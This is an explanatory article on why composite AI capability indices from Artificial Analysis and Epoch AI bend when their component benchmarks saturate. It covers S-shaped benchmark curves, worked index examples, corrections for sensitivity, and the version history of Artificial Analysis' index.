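# Bends in composite AI capability indices when component benchmarks saturate

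## What a composite capability index is and what can bend it

A composite capability index is a single number that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs on many tests. Publishers use these indices to rank models and chart progress over time. Two of the best known come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The line on such a chart depends on the tests as well as the models, so it can flatten, steepen or jump even when models keep improving at the same pace.

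A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, while FrontierMath contains much harder mathematics, some at research level.

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Comparing two models also requires someone to have run both on the same benchmark, and often nobody has. Combining easy and hard benchmarks into one index is a way round these limits.

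### The S-shaped curve

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, and that spread determines how scores grow as models improve. While models can do only the easiest tasks, scores stay near the bottom and gains in ability barely raise them. Once ability reaches the range where most of the tasks lie, each further gain brings many tasks within reach, and scores rise quickly and roughly in a straight line. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain, and the same gain in ability again adds little. Plotted against ability, the scores form a stretched S. Ho and colleagues chose this shape as a simple approximation, and they note that benchmark scores have roughly followed it, both over time and as developers used more computing power for training.

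Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics benchmarks show models nearing the top of one benchmark while still scoring low on the next. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school competition. In August 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. GSM8K alone could have shown at most eight percentage points of improvement after March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before it saturates.

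Some curves are steeper than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal overall difficulty: ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks. On Epoch AI's capability scale, a model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner.

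The top of the S is the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. It is often below 100% because some answer keys or automatic tests wrongly reject correct work. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the hardest tier of FrontierMath's first version, so even a mathematician who made no mistakes could have expected to score only about 60% on that tier. The bottom of the S can also be above zero, because random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

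Headroom is the distance between the best current score on a benchmark and the benchmark's ceiling. If the ceiling is 60% and the best model scores 54%, the headroom is 6 points, not the 46 points between 54% and 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, it calls this stagnation.

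To put a number on this they took the five best scores on each benchmark and compared the gap between the best (*s*₁) and the fifth (*s*₅) with the noise to be expected from a test of *n* questions:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, *R* is that gap measured in standard errors, and *S* is the saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, *R* is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first model led the fifth by 11.4 points, and *S* is 0.22.

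By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (*S* of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had very high saturation (at least 0.9). These counts depend heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Using the full 500 questions would lower MATH-500's *S* from 0.92 to about 0.14, which they would class as low. When they tested this choice, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five classes, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more dependable than the counts.

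A second limitation matters more for composite indices. The formula uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so a high *S* can mean that scores have stalled below the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, has an *S* of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. A component stuck at 79% may rise again when a new kind of model arrives, while MATH-500, with a best score of 99.2%, can add almost nothing more to an index.

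In their joint statistical analysis, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, which fits the idea that developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed target, though the data cannot establish that cause. When age was considered alone, the trend was weak and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks from the past 24 months saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula for *S* includes *n*.

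Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as those with multiple-choice or other closed answers. This comparison is fairly solid because the two groups had 31 and 28 benchmarks of similar age. Private test questions did not help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

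### Two designs

The benchmarks in a composite index are its components, and its basket is the set of components and weights in use at a given time. There are two main ways to combine the component scores into one number.

A weighted-average index multiplies each component score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such an index. Version 5.0.1 has nine components in four categories, and each category counts for 25%. A gain of ten points on a component with a weight of 15% raises any model's index by 1.5 points. The company converts component scores that are not percentages. For example, AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which is a relative rating based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The company maps ratings from 500 to 2,500 onto a scale from 0 to 1, so its choice of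 range sets that component's ceiling.

A fitted-scale index uses all the available scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. An AI model does not have to take every test, and a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The inputs cover 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports results for 264 models.

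| | Weighted average (Artificial Analysis) | Fitted scale (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each model's scores on the same nine components | Whatever scores exist for a model, with a minimum of four |
| Unit | Points on a scale from 0 to 100 | Points on an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
| Upper limit | 100 on paper; in practice the weighted average of the components' ceilings | None |
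| Old scores when a benchmark is added | They do not carry over; each model needs a new total | They may shift slightly, because the publisher estimates all models together again |

The last row has practical effects. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a gallery of model scores, shows no total for a model without one under version 5.0, even if the model had one under version 4.3.2. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model.

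Both designs combine many skills into one number. Ho and colleagues concede that ability is not really one-dimensional. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general level, and worse on one that involves images. The choice of components therefore affects which models lead, and by how much.

### Four causes of a bend

A chart of an index over time usually plots the frontier series, the best score any model has reached by each date. A bend is a change in the slope of that line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for instance, places an upward bend in April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster.

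A version break is a jump in level or a change in slope where the publisher changed the basket of benchmarks, the grading or the scale. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, although the models had not become worse.

**The models' rate of improvement changed.** Most readers assume this cause when they see a bend. In a hypothetical case, laboratories adopt a better training method, and their models go from gaining 6 index points a year to gaining 12, while the basket of benchmarks stays the same and has ample headroom.

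**Components reached their ceilings.** Once a component reaches its ceiling, it can't raise a weighted average any further, however much the models improve. Suppose an index averages four tests equally, and each rises by 8 points a year. If two of them reach their ceilings while the other two keep rising at the same rate, the index slows from 8 points a year to 4. Scores also barely move while a test is too hard for the models, so an index can steepen when models first start making progress on its hardest components. A fitted scale has no ceiling, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a benchmark separates models poorly when they are all far above its level, so a fitted scale also depends on a supply of harder tests.

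**The publisher changed the basket, the grading or the scale.** If a publisher replaced a school mathematics test, on which the leading model scores 97%, with a physics test on which it scores 10%, and each had a weight of one tenth, the index would fall by 8.7 points overnight. The new test would also leave far more room for improvement, so the index's slope may change as well as its level. Grading changes tend to be smaller and easier to miss. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that mark some of the answers and attributed a slight rise in scores to more robust grading.

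**The set of models or settings changed.** Many current models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer, and the tester chooses how much. If a publisher that had always tested models at their default setting switched to the maximum in June, the June models might appear to gain 5 points that the spring models would also have gained at that setting. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78% with it, and its index value rose from 138.1 to 142.5, more than a fifth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI now takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, which treats models more uniformly, but the result still depends on which settings have been tested. Gaps in coverage have a similar effect, since a strong model with too few scores is missing from the frontier series.

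These causes often coincide, so the date of a bend is weak evidence of its cause. Publishers tend to replace component benchmarks when leading models score near the maximum, so a flattening and a version break can appear close together on the chart. Model progress can also coincide with a change in test settings. Epoch AI observes that the 2024 acceleration roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, which also introduced effort settings that testers can adjust.

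## Working out how much a fixed average flattens as its benchmarks fill up

A weighted average can lose half its yearly growth even while models improve at a steady pace. The size of the loss depends on how hard the component benchmarks are, how steeply their scores rise and how much weight each one has. Once those figures are known or assumed, simple algebra gives the loss.

### From one benchmark to the whole index

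Let *C* stand for a model's capability, on a scale whose unit is arbitrary. The S-shaped curve of benchmark *i* is then

*score*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ + (*m*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) × *p*ᵢ

*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(*C* − *d*ᵢ)))

where *f*ᵢ is the floor, *m*ᵢ the ceiling, *d*ᵢ the difficulty and *a*ᵢ the steepness. The quantity *p*ᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the score has climbed from floor to ceiling. It equals one half when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues use this curve, known as a logistic curve, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

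With weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1, and scores written as fractions, a weighted-average index on a scale from 0 to 100 is

*I* = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ × *score*ᵢ

Exam designers do the same addition question by question. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives the example of a four-question test and a candidate whose chances of answering each question correctly are 73%, 57%, 69% and 62%. The candidate's expected score is the sum of these chances, 2.61 out of 4. Repeating the sum at every level of ability gives a curve for the whole test, whose shape depends on the mix of questions. In one of the textbook's exercises, ten questions of evenly spaced difficulty produce a nearly straight line that flattens only near the top.

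The slope of the index comes from differentiating the sum. For a single benchmark, one extra unit of capability raises the score by *a*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The last factor is what produces the flattening. It is 0.25 when the score is halfway up, 0.09 when it is 90% of the way up and 0.01 when it is 99% of the way up. Adding the benchmarks together and letting capability change over time gives

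growth of the index = *S* × growth of capability

*S* = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ (*m*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

*S* is the basket's sensitivity, the number of index points that one extra unit of capability adds. It changes as models improve, because every *p*ᵢ changes. Once all the components are nearly full, each *p*ᵢ is close to 1 and each term in the sum is close to zero, so the index hardly moves even if capability grows quickly.

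The steepness of a component's curve affects when it contributes to the index, but not how much it can contribute in total. Epoch AI's figures for ARC-AGI and WeirdML imply that, at the midpoint of each benchmark's curve, one point on Epoch AI's scale adds about 5.3 percentage points to the ARC-AGI score and about 2.0 to the WeirdML score. The most a component can add to the index is its weight times the distance from its floor to its ceiling. A multiple-choice test with a weight of 20%, a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95% can therefore add 14 points, and the steeper its curve, the narrower the range of capability over which it adds most of them.

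*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same slope formula for AI scores that rise over time, and also compares the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of time. On later scores, the logistic curves had a typical error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the straight lines, and did better in eight of ten categories. This modestly supports the S-shape, but the small difference suggests that the two are hard to tell apart over a limited period.

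### A worked example with five benchmarks

Suppose an index averages five benchmarks with equal weights. Their difficulties are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each has a steepness of 1, and scores can range from 0% to 100%. The best model's capability starts at −2 and rises by 2 units every year.

| Year | Capability | Scores on the five benchmarks, easiest first (%) | Index | Gain over the year | Sensitivity |
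|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2.8 | – | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50, 12, 2, 0, 0 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 88, 50, 12, 2, 0 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 98, 88, 50, 12, 2 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 100, 98, 88, 50, 12 | 69.6 | 19.6 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 100, 100, 98, 88, 50 | 87.2 | 17.6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 100, 100, 100, 98, 88 | 97.2 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

Between year 4 and year 6 the yearly gain falls from about 20 points to 10, so progress appears to halve even though the models are still improving at the same rate. The gain shrinks because the models have already solved the tasks in the easier benchmarks, and the basket contains no harder ones to take their place. The index would gain 2.4 points in year 7 and only 0.4 in year 8.

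In the early years, the average misleads in the opposite direction. Gains rise from 10 points to almost 20 because more benchmarks come within reach, so a reader with only the first three years of data might report an acceleration. From year 1 to year 5, the gains stay between 17.6 and 19.6 points. A fixed average is a fair guide to the pace of progress during this period because one benchmark enters the steep part of its curve as another leaves it.

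Saturation can also hide a real acceleration. If capability growth doubled after year 5, from 2 units a year to 4, capability would reach 12 by year 6, and the index would gain 12.4 of the 12.8 points remaining. It gained 17.6 points the year before, so the chart would show a slowdown during the fastest year of progress in the series.

Suppose the publisher replaces the two easiest benchmarks in year 5 with new ones of difficulty 10 and 12. The same model, with a capability of 8, scores 12% and 2% on the new benchmarks instead of 100% on each of the old ones, so its index falls from 87.2 to 50.0. Over the following year, the index gains 19.6 points instead of the 10.0 it would have gained with the old benchmarks. A chart that joined the two versions would show a collapse followed by a return to full-speed growth, even though capability grew by 2 units a year throughout. Version 4.0 of Artificial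 Analysis' index caused this kind of drop.

### Other baskets, same models

The even spacing in the example is a favourable case, since publishers have to use the benchmarks that exist. In the next table, capability still grows 2 units a year from the same starting point, and only the basket changes.

| Basket | Index gain in years 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Original: difficulties 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10.0, 17.6, 19.6, 19.6, 17.6, 10.0 |
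| Gap: difficulties 0, 2, 8, 10, 12 | 9.6, 15.3, 10.0, 4.7, 10.3, 17.3 |
| Bunched: difficulties 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 1.9, 11.6, 36.1, 36.1, 11.6, 1.9 |
| Original difficulties, every ceiling at 95% | 9.5, 16.7, 18.6, 18.6, 16.7, 9.5 |
| Original difficulties, 40% weight on the easiest and 15% on each of the others | 17.0, 22.7, 17.2, 15.1, 13.3, 7.5 |
| Original difficulties, 40% weight on the hardest and 15% on each of the others | 7.5, 13.3, 15.1, 17.2, 22.7, 17.0 |

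A gap between benchmark difficulties slows the index's growth in the middle of the series. Growth falls by two thirds between year 2 and year 4, while models' capability moves from the difficulty of the second benchmark to that of the third, and then more than triples. The index is only 42 in year 4, so a reader who associates saturation with scores in the nineties would have no reason to suspect it as the cause.

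A small example is the plain average of two mathematics benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, in Epoch AI's published scores for four models of increasing strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 4%, o1-mini 24%, o3-mini 44% and GPT-5 59%, with the last three at high reasoning effort. The average rises by 5.4 points for each point on Epoch AI's capability scale between o1-mini and o3-mini, but by only 1.6 between o3-mini and GPT-5. Over that last step, OTIS Mock AIME rose from 77% to 91%, which left little room for further gains, while FrontierMath reached only 27%. The example is somewhat circular, because Epoch AI estimates its capability scale partly from these same scores, and it covers only four models. It still shows that the average of an easy test and a hard one can flatten at 59%.

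When benchmarks are close together in difficulty, the index rises quickly and then flattens. All five benchmarks in the third row fill up within about three years, during which the index gains 36 points a year at its fastest. After that, it can't register further progress. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead for this reason, since raw scores don't show how steep the benchmarks are or how far apart they lie. The textbook on item response theory gives a lopsided example, a ten-question test with eight fairly easy questions and two hard ones. Its curve climbs sharply at low ability and then stays nearly flat for a long stretch, because the two hard questions can add little to the total.

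Ceilings below 100% barely change the shape of the series. In the example, they reduce every gain by 5%, and the apparent halving at the end remains. However, they can lead readers to overestimate how far the index can still rise. In year 6 it stands at 92.3, which is 2.7 points below its highest attainable value of 95, but a reader who assumes a maximum of 100 would expect almost 8 points of room.

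The two unequal weightings use the same models and the same test results. Growth peaks in year 2 and declines every year after that when the easiest benchmark has 40% of the weight, but it increases every year until year 5 when the hardest does. A publisher could choose either weighting in good faith, and one chart would suggest that AI progress was slowing down while the other would suggest that it was speeding up.

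### Dividing the growth by the sensitivity

The slope formula also works backwards. Dividing the growth of the index by the sensitivity gives the growth of capability:

growth of capability = growth of the index / *S*

In year 6 of the original example, the index gained 10.0 points. Sensitivity fell from 7.5 at the start of the year to 2.5 at the end, an average of 5.0. Dividing the gain by that average gives 2 units, the true rate. Dividing by the starting sensitivity would give 1.3 units, and dividing by the final sensitivity would give 4.

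When sensitivity changes a lot between two readings, it is safer to skip the division and read capability directly from the curve. An index of 87.2 corresponds to a capability of 8 and an index of 97.2 to a capability of 10, so the gain is 2 units. This works because the curve always rises, so each index value corresponds to exactly one level of capability.

Medical researchers face the same problem with tests of memory and reasoning. Many healthy people score near the maximum on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia. *Cognitive lifestyle jointly predicts longitudinal cognitive decline and mortality risk* points out that a one-point drop from a high score does not represent the same loss of ability as a one-point drop from a low score. It therefore transforms the scores using an assumed curve before fitting any trend.

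Skipping this step can change the shape of a trend even when raw and corrected scores agree closely. In *Longitudinal change in restricted and repetitive behaviors from 8-36 months*, a study of toddlers, the two kinds of score correlated very strongly, but the raw averages showed a decline that flattened as the children grew older, possibly because many of the older toddlers had reached the bottom of the scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, tested the problem on simulated data, where they knew the true growth. With 10% to 40% of the data at the ceiling, ordinary growth models led to the wrong choice of curve and misjudged the amount of change. A high correlation between an index and a better measure of capability is therefore weak evidence that the index correctly shows whether growth has slowed.

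### How far the answer depends on the assumed curves

The correction depends on accurate curves, and near the ceiling a small error in them has large effects. Suppose the true ceiling of every benchmark in the example is 95%, but an analyst assumes 100% when converting the index back to capability. The analyst would find growth of 1.8, 1.3 and 0.5 units in years 5, 6 and 7, when the true figure is 2 units each year. The corrected figures would still flatten, and this would look like a real slowdown in the models' progress.

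The exact shape of the S-curve also matters. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 88.1%, then to 98.2% and 99.75%, these are three equal steps in capability on a logistic curve. Test theorists also use the cumulative normal curve, which looks almost the same but approaches its ceiling more quickly. On that curve, the second step is 22% smaller than the first, and the third is 40% smaller than the first. Whether capability growth appears to have slowed therefore depends on which curve is used. The two differ mainly in their tails, where a few errors in the answer key are enough to obscure the difference.

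Existing data are seldom enough to settle the choice of curve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of growth curve to the best scores over time on five benchmarks, with seven to ten data points for each. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 94% fitted best, but only slightly better than a straight line (fit statistics of 25.9 and 27.0, where lower is better). Straight lines fitted best on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the programming test HumanEval, the best curve levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, an S-shaped curve fitted clearly better than a line, but the data could not distinguish between two kinds of S-curve. Krakauer also plotted scores against dates, so the fitted curves depend both on how each benchmark's scores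 rise with capability and on how fast models improve. A ceiling estimated this way is a weak basis for deciding whether the pace of improvement has changed.

Random error in the index also causes larger errors in the capability estimate as the benchmarks fill up. At a capability of 4 in the original example, an error of one index point shifts the estimate by 0.1 units, or about two and a half weeks of progress. At a capability of 10, the same error shifts it by about 0.4 units, or ten weeks. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales*, measured a similar loss of information, meaning the precision with which a test places someone on the scale. They studied a seven-item questionnaire that asks schoolchildren how confident they are with digital technology. It gave 83% less information about fourth graders two standard deviations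 above average than about average ones, and 95% less for eighth graders. No later correction can restore the lost information.

The choice of unit for capability does not affect the predicted scores. They stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every steepness halved, or if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty. The number of units gained per year therefore means little by itself, but the ratio between one year's growth and another's does not depend on the unit. Estimating the difficulties and steepnesses from many models' scores, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, makes the correction more reliable than guessing them would, though it still requires choosing a curve.

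A more basic assumption is that one number describes a model's capability. Krakauer found that a single underlying factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contained only four models, and saturation alone can weaken the correlations between benchmarks, so the fall is suggestive at most. If reasoning and factual recall do improve at different rates, each component needs its own capability term, and the index's growth becomes a weighted mixture of several rates that one division cannot separate.

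### When the slowdown is real

Saturation lowers gains only on benchmarks whose scores are near the maximum. If benchmarks with plenty of room to improve also slow down, the ceilings alone don't explain the flattening.

Suppose that after year 4 of the original example, when the index stands at 69.6, the models' rate of improvement really halves, to 1 unit a year. The index then gains 9.3 points in year 5, close to the 10.0 points it gains in year 6 of the original example, where only saturation slows it. The two charts would show much the same bend, but the component scores differ sharply. With saturation alone, the hardest benchmark rises from 12% to 50% in year 5 and to 88% in year 6, without slowing. With the real slowdown, it reaches only 27% in year 5, and the next hardest rises from 50% to 73% instead of 88%.

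Raw percentage gains are an imperfect guide to capability growth even on a benchmark with headroom, since a score rises more slowly at 10% than at 50%. Converting scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), removes this difficulty. On a logistic curve the log-odds equal *a*(*C* − *d*), so they rise by the same amount every year if capability grows steadily. Scores of 12%, 50% and 88% become −2, 0 and 2. A move from 12% to 27% takes the log-odds from −2 to −1, half the normal step, which matches the halved growth. For a benchmark with a floor or a lower ceiling, *p* has to be the share of the available range, not the raw score.

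*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual questions. It sets aside every question that the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answered correctly, and estimates newer models' capability from the rest. This can recover headroom from a benchmark whose total score looks almost full, if the publisher releases results for each question.

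The same work tried to estimate capability from the saturated questions alone by having an AI judge compare how two models reached their correct answers. For models released from late 2025 to early 2026, the judge's prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of its predecessors. But in mathematics and science, the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on periods from early 2024 to early 2026, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method can fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when a genuine bend is most likely, so unsaturated questions are better evidence where they exist.

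A benchmark that has stalled well below 100% may already be at its true ceiling, in which case it has no real headroom left. A slowdown on one component may reflect a single skill, so it is stronger evidence of a general slowdown when it also appears on benchmarks that test different skills.

Saturation and a real slowdown can also happen at the same time. If the models' growth halved after year 5 in the original example, the index would gain 6.3 points in year 6, down from 17.6 the year before. Saturation would have caused 7.6 points of that 11.3-point fall even if the models had kept growing at the same rate, and their slower growth accounts for the other 3.7. Someone judging the slowdown from the chart alone would put it at almost two thirds instead of half.

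## What Artificial Analysis changed in each version of its index

Artificial Analysis has replaced nearly all the tests in its index since launching it in January 2024. None of the ten tests in version 3.0 (September 2025) remained unchanged in version 5.0 thirteen months later. Artificial Analysis dropped some tests because leading models had saturated them, and replaced others with tests of practical work or tests with private questions. Several updates changed only how the tests were scored.

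### The record from 1.0 to 5.0.1

The dates and components below come from Artificial Analysis' version history, and the reasons for the changes come from the company's announcements. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line.

| Version | In force | Added or upgraded | Removed | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 to 10 February 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | – |
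| 2.0 | 11 February to 4 August 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | – |
| 2.1 | 5 to 6 August 2025 | IFBench (following exact instructions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | – |
| 2.2 | 6 August to 1 September 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | None | – |
| 3.0 | 2 September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | None | – |
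| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work in 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) | MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice exam), AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | – |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, the older editions of the upgraded tests | Saturation of IFBench; more agentic work |
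| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | New grader models, corrected τ³-Banking | None | More reliable grading |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (questions on professional documents) | GPQA Diamond | Saturation of GPQA Diamond; realism; private tests |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Realism; private tests; less saturation |
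| 4.3.1 | September 2026 | New judge models for head-to-head comparisons | None | Judges brought up to current versions |
| 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | New method of calculating Elo ratings | None | – |
| 5.0 | October to November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | – |
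| 5.0.1 | From November 2026 | Improved CritPt grading | None | More robust grading |

A dash in the last column means that the version history lists the changes without explaining them. The history has almost no entries for the first nineteen months, but some of the missing information can be inferred from later ones. For instance, version 2.0 must have contained MATH-500 and AIME 2024, because version 2.1 removed them. The entry for 3.0 lists MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench as "included", so it is unclear whether they were new.

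Artificial Analysis kept some tests in its index only briefly. It removed AIME 2025 after about five months, and it added Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking in June 2026 and removed both in September.

Artificial Analysis has also changed its procedures within a version, so two scores labelled "4.0" can come from slightly different ones. While version 4.0 was in use, the company replaced the AI graders for two tests because the earlier graders had become obsolete. It also updated the GDPval-AA ratings used in the index after fixing a problem with failed software environments.

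### The leading score at each change

Comparing the top score before and after an update can badly understate the break, because newly released models can take first place. On 7 June 2026, a copy of the leaderboard published by MEO Advisors showed Claude Opus 4.8 in first place with 61.4. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 nine days later, Opus 4.8 scored 56, a drop of about five points. The top score fell by only about one point, to 60, because first place had gone to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June.

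| Change | Leading score before | Leading score after | Same model under both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0, January 2026 | 73 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) | 50 (GPT-5.2) | GPT-5.2: 73 to 50 |
| 4.0 to 4.1, June 2026 | 61 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 to 56 |
| 4.1 to 4.1.1, August 2026 | 60 (Claude Fable 5, mid-July) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | Most models: less than 1 point |
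| 4.1.1 to 4.3, September 2026 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Claude Opus 5: 63 to 51 |

The scores of 73 come from Aigazine, and the 50 from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The mid-July figure comes from the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), where the top three models were within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5 came out a week after that ranking, so the rise from 60 to 63 is mostly due to a new model. The last row covers two updates, 4.2 and 4.3, released within days of each other.

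Joining these figures into one series would put the best model of September 2026 twenty points behind the best of December 2025. Within version 4.0, where the set of benchmarks stayed the same for five months, the leading score rose 11 points, from 50 to 61, about half as much as it had dropped when that version was introduced.

### Why three tests left in version 4.0

Artificial Analysis's version history lists the removal of MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench without giving a reason. The usual explanation, that these benchmarks were saturated, comes from journalists. VentureBeat cited the company for the fall in scores from 73 to 50, but explained in its own words that the change restored room for improvement. The only person it quoted on saturation was a commenter on X. The Decoder described the new results as less saturated, also without quoting the company.

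The fullest case appears in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. On AIME 2025, the two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 96.9% and 96.7%, which left little room for improvement. The article gives no score for LiveCodeBench, so the evidence for saturation on that test is weaker. Saturation is a probable reason for at least two of the removals, and Artificial Analysis did give it as a reason for dropping other tests later in the year.

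The new tests were much harder. GPT-5.2 led CritPt with 11.5%, according to VentureBeat. Version 4.0 also introduced four categories, each weighted at 25%. The version history does not list the previous weights, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the 23-point fall came from the new tests rather than the new weights.

The update also changed what the index rewarded. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 54%, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so it scored only 12% on the second measure. Each measure counted for 6.25% of the index. A model that learned more facts but kept the same hallucination rate would improve only on the first.

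### Saturated tests and changes of purpose

Artificial Analysis removed IFBench in version 4.1 because it no longer distinguished leading models well enough. In version 4.2, it removed GPQA Diamond, which it described as saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both removals were clearly due to saturation, but the company also made larger changes in each version for other reasons.

Replacing the saturated GPQA Diamond explains at most about half of Claude Opus 5's fall of about 12 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. GPQA Diamond carried 6% of the weight, so replacing it could lower a model's total by at most 6 points, and only if the model went from 100% on GPQA Diamond to zero on its replacement. By version 4.3, tests that were not in version 4.1.1 carried 40% of the weight.

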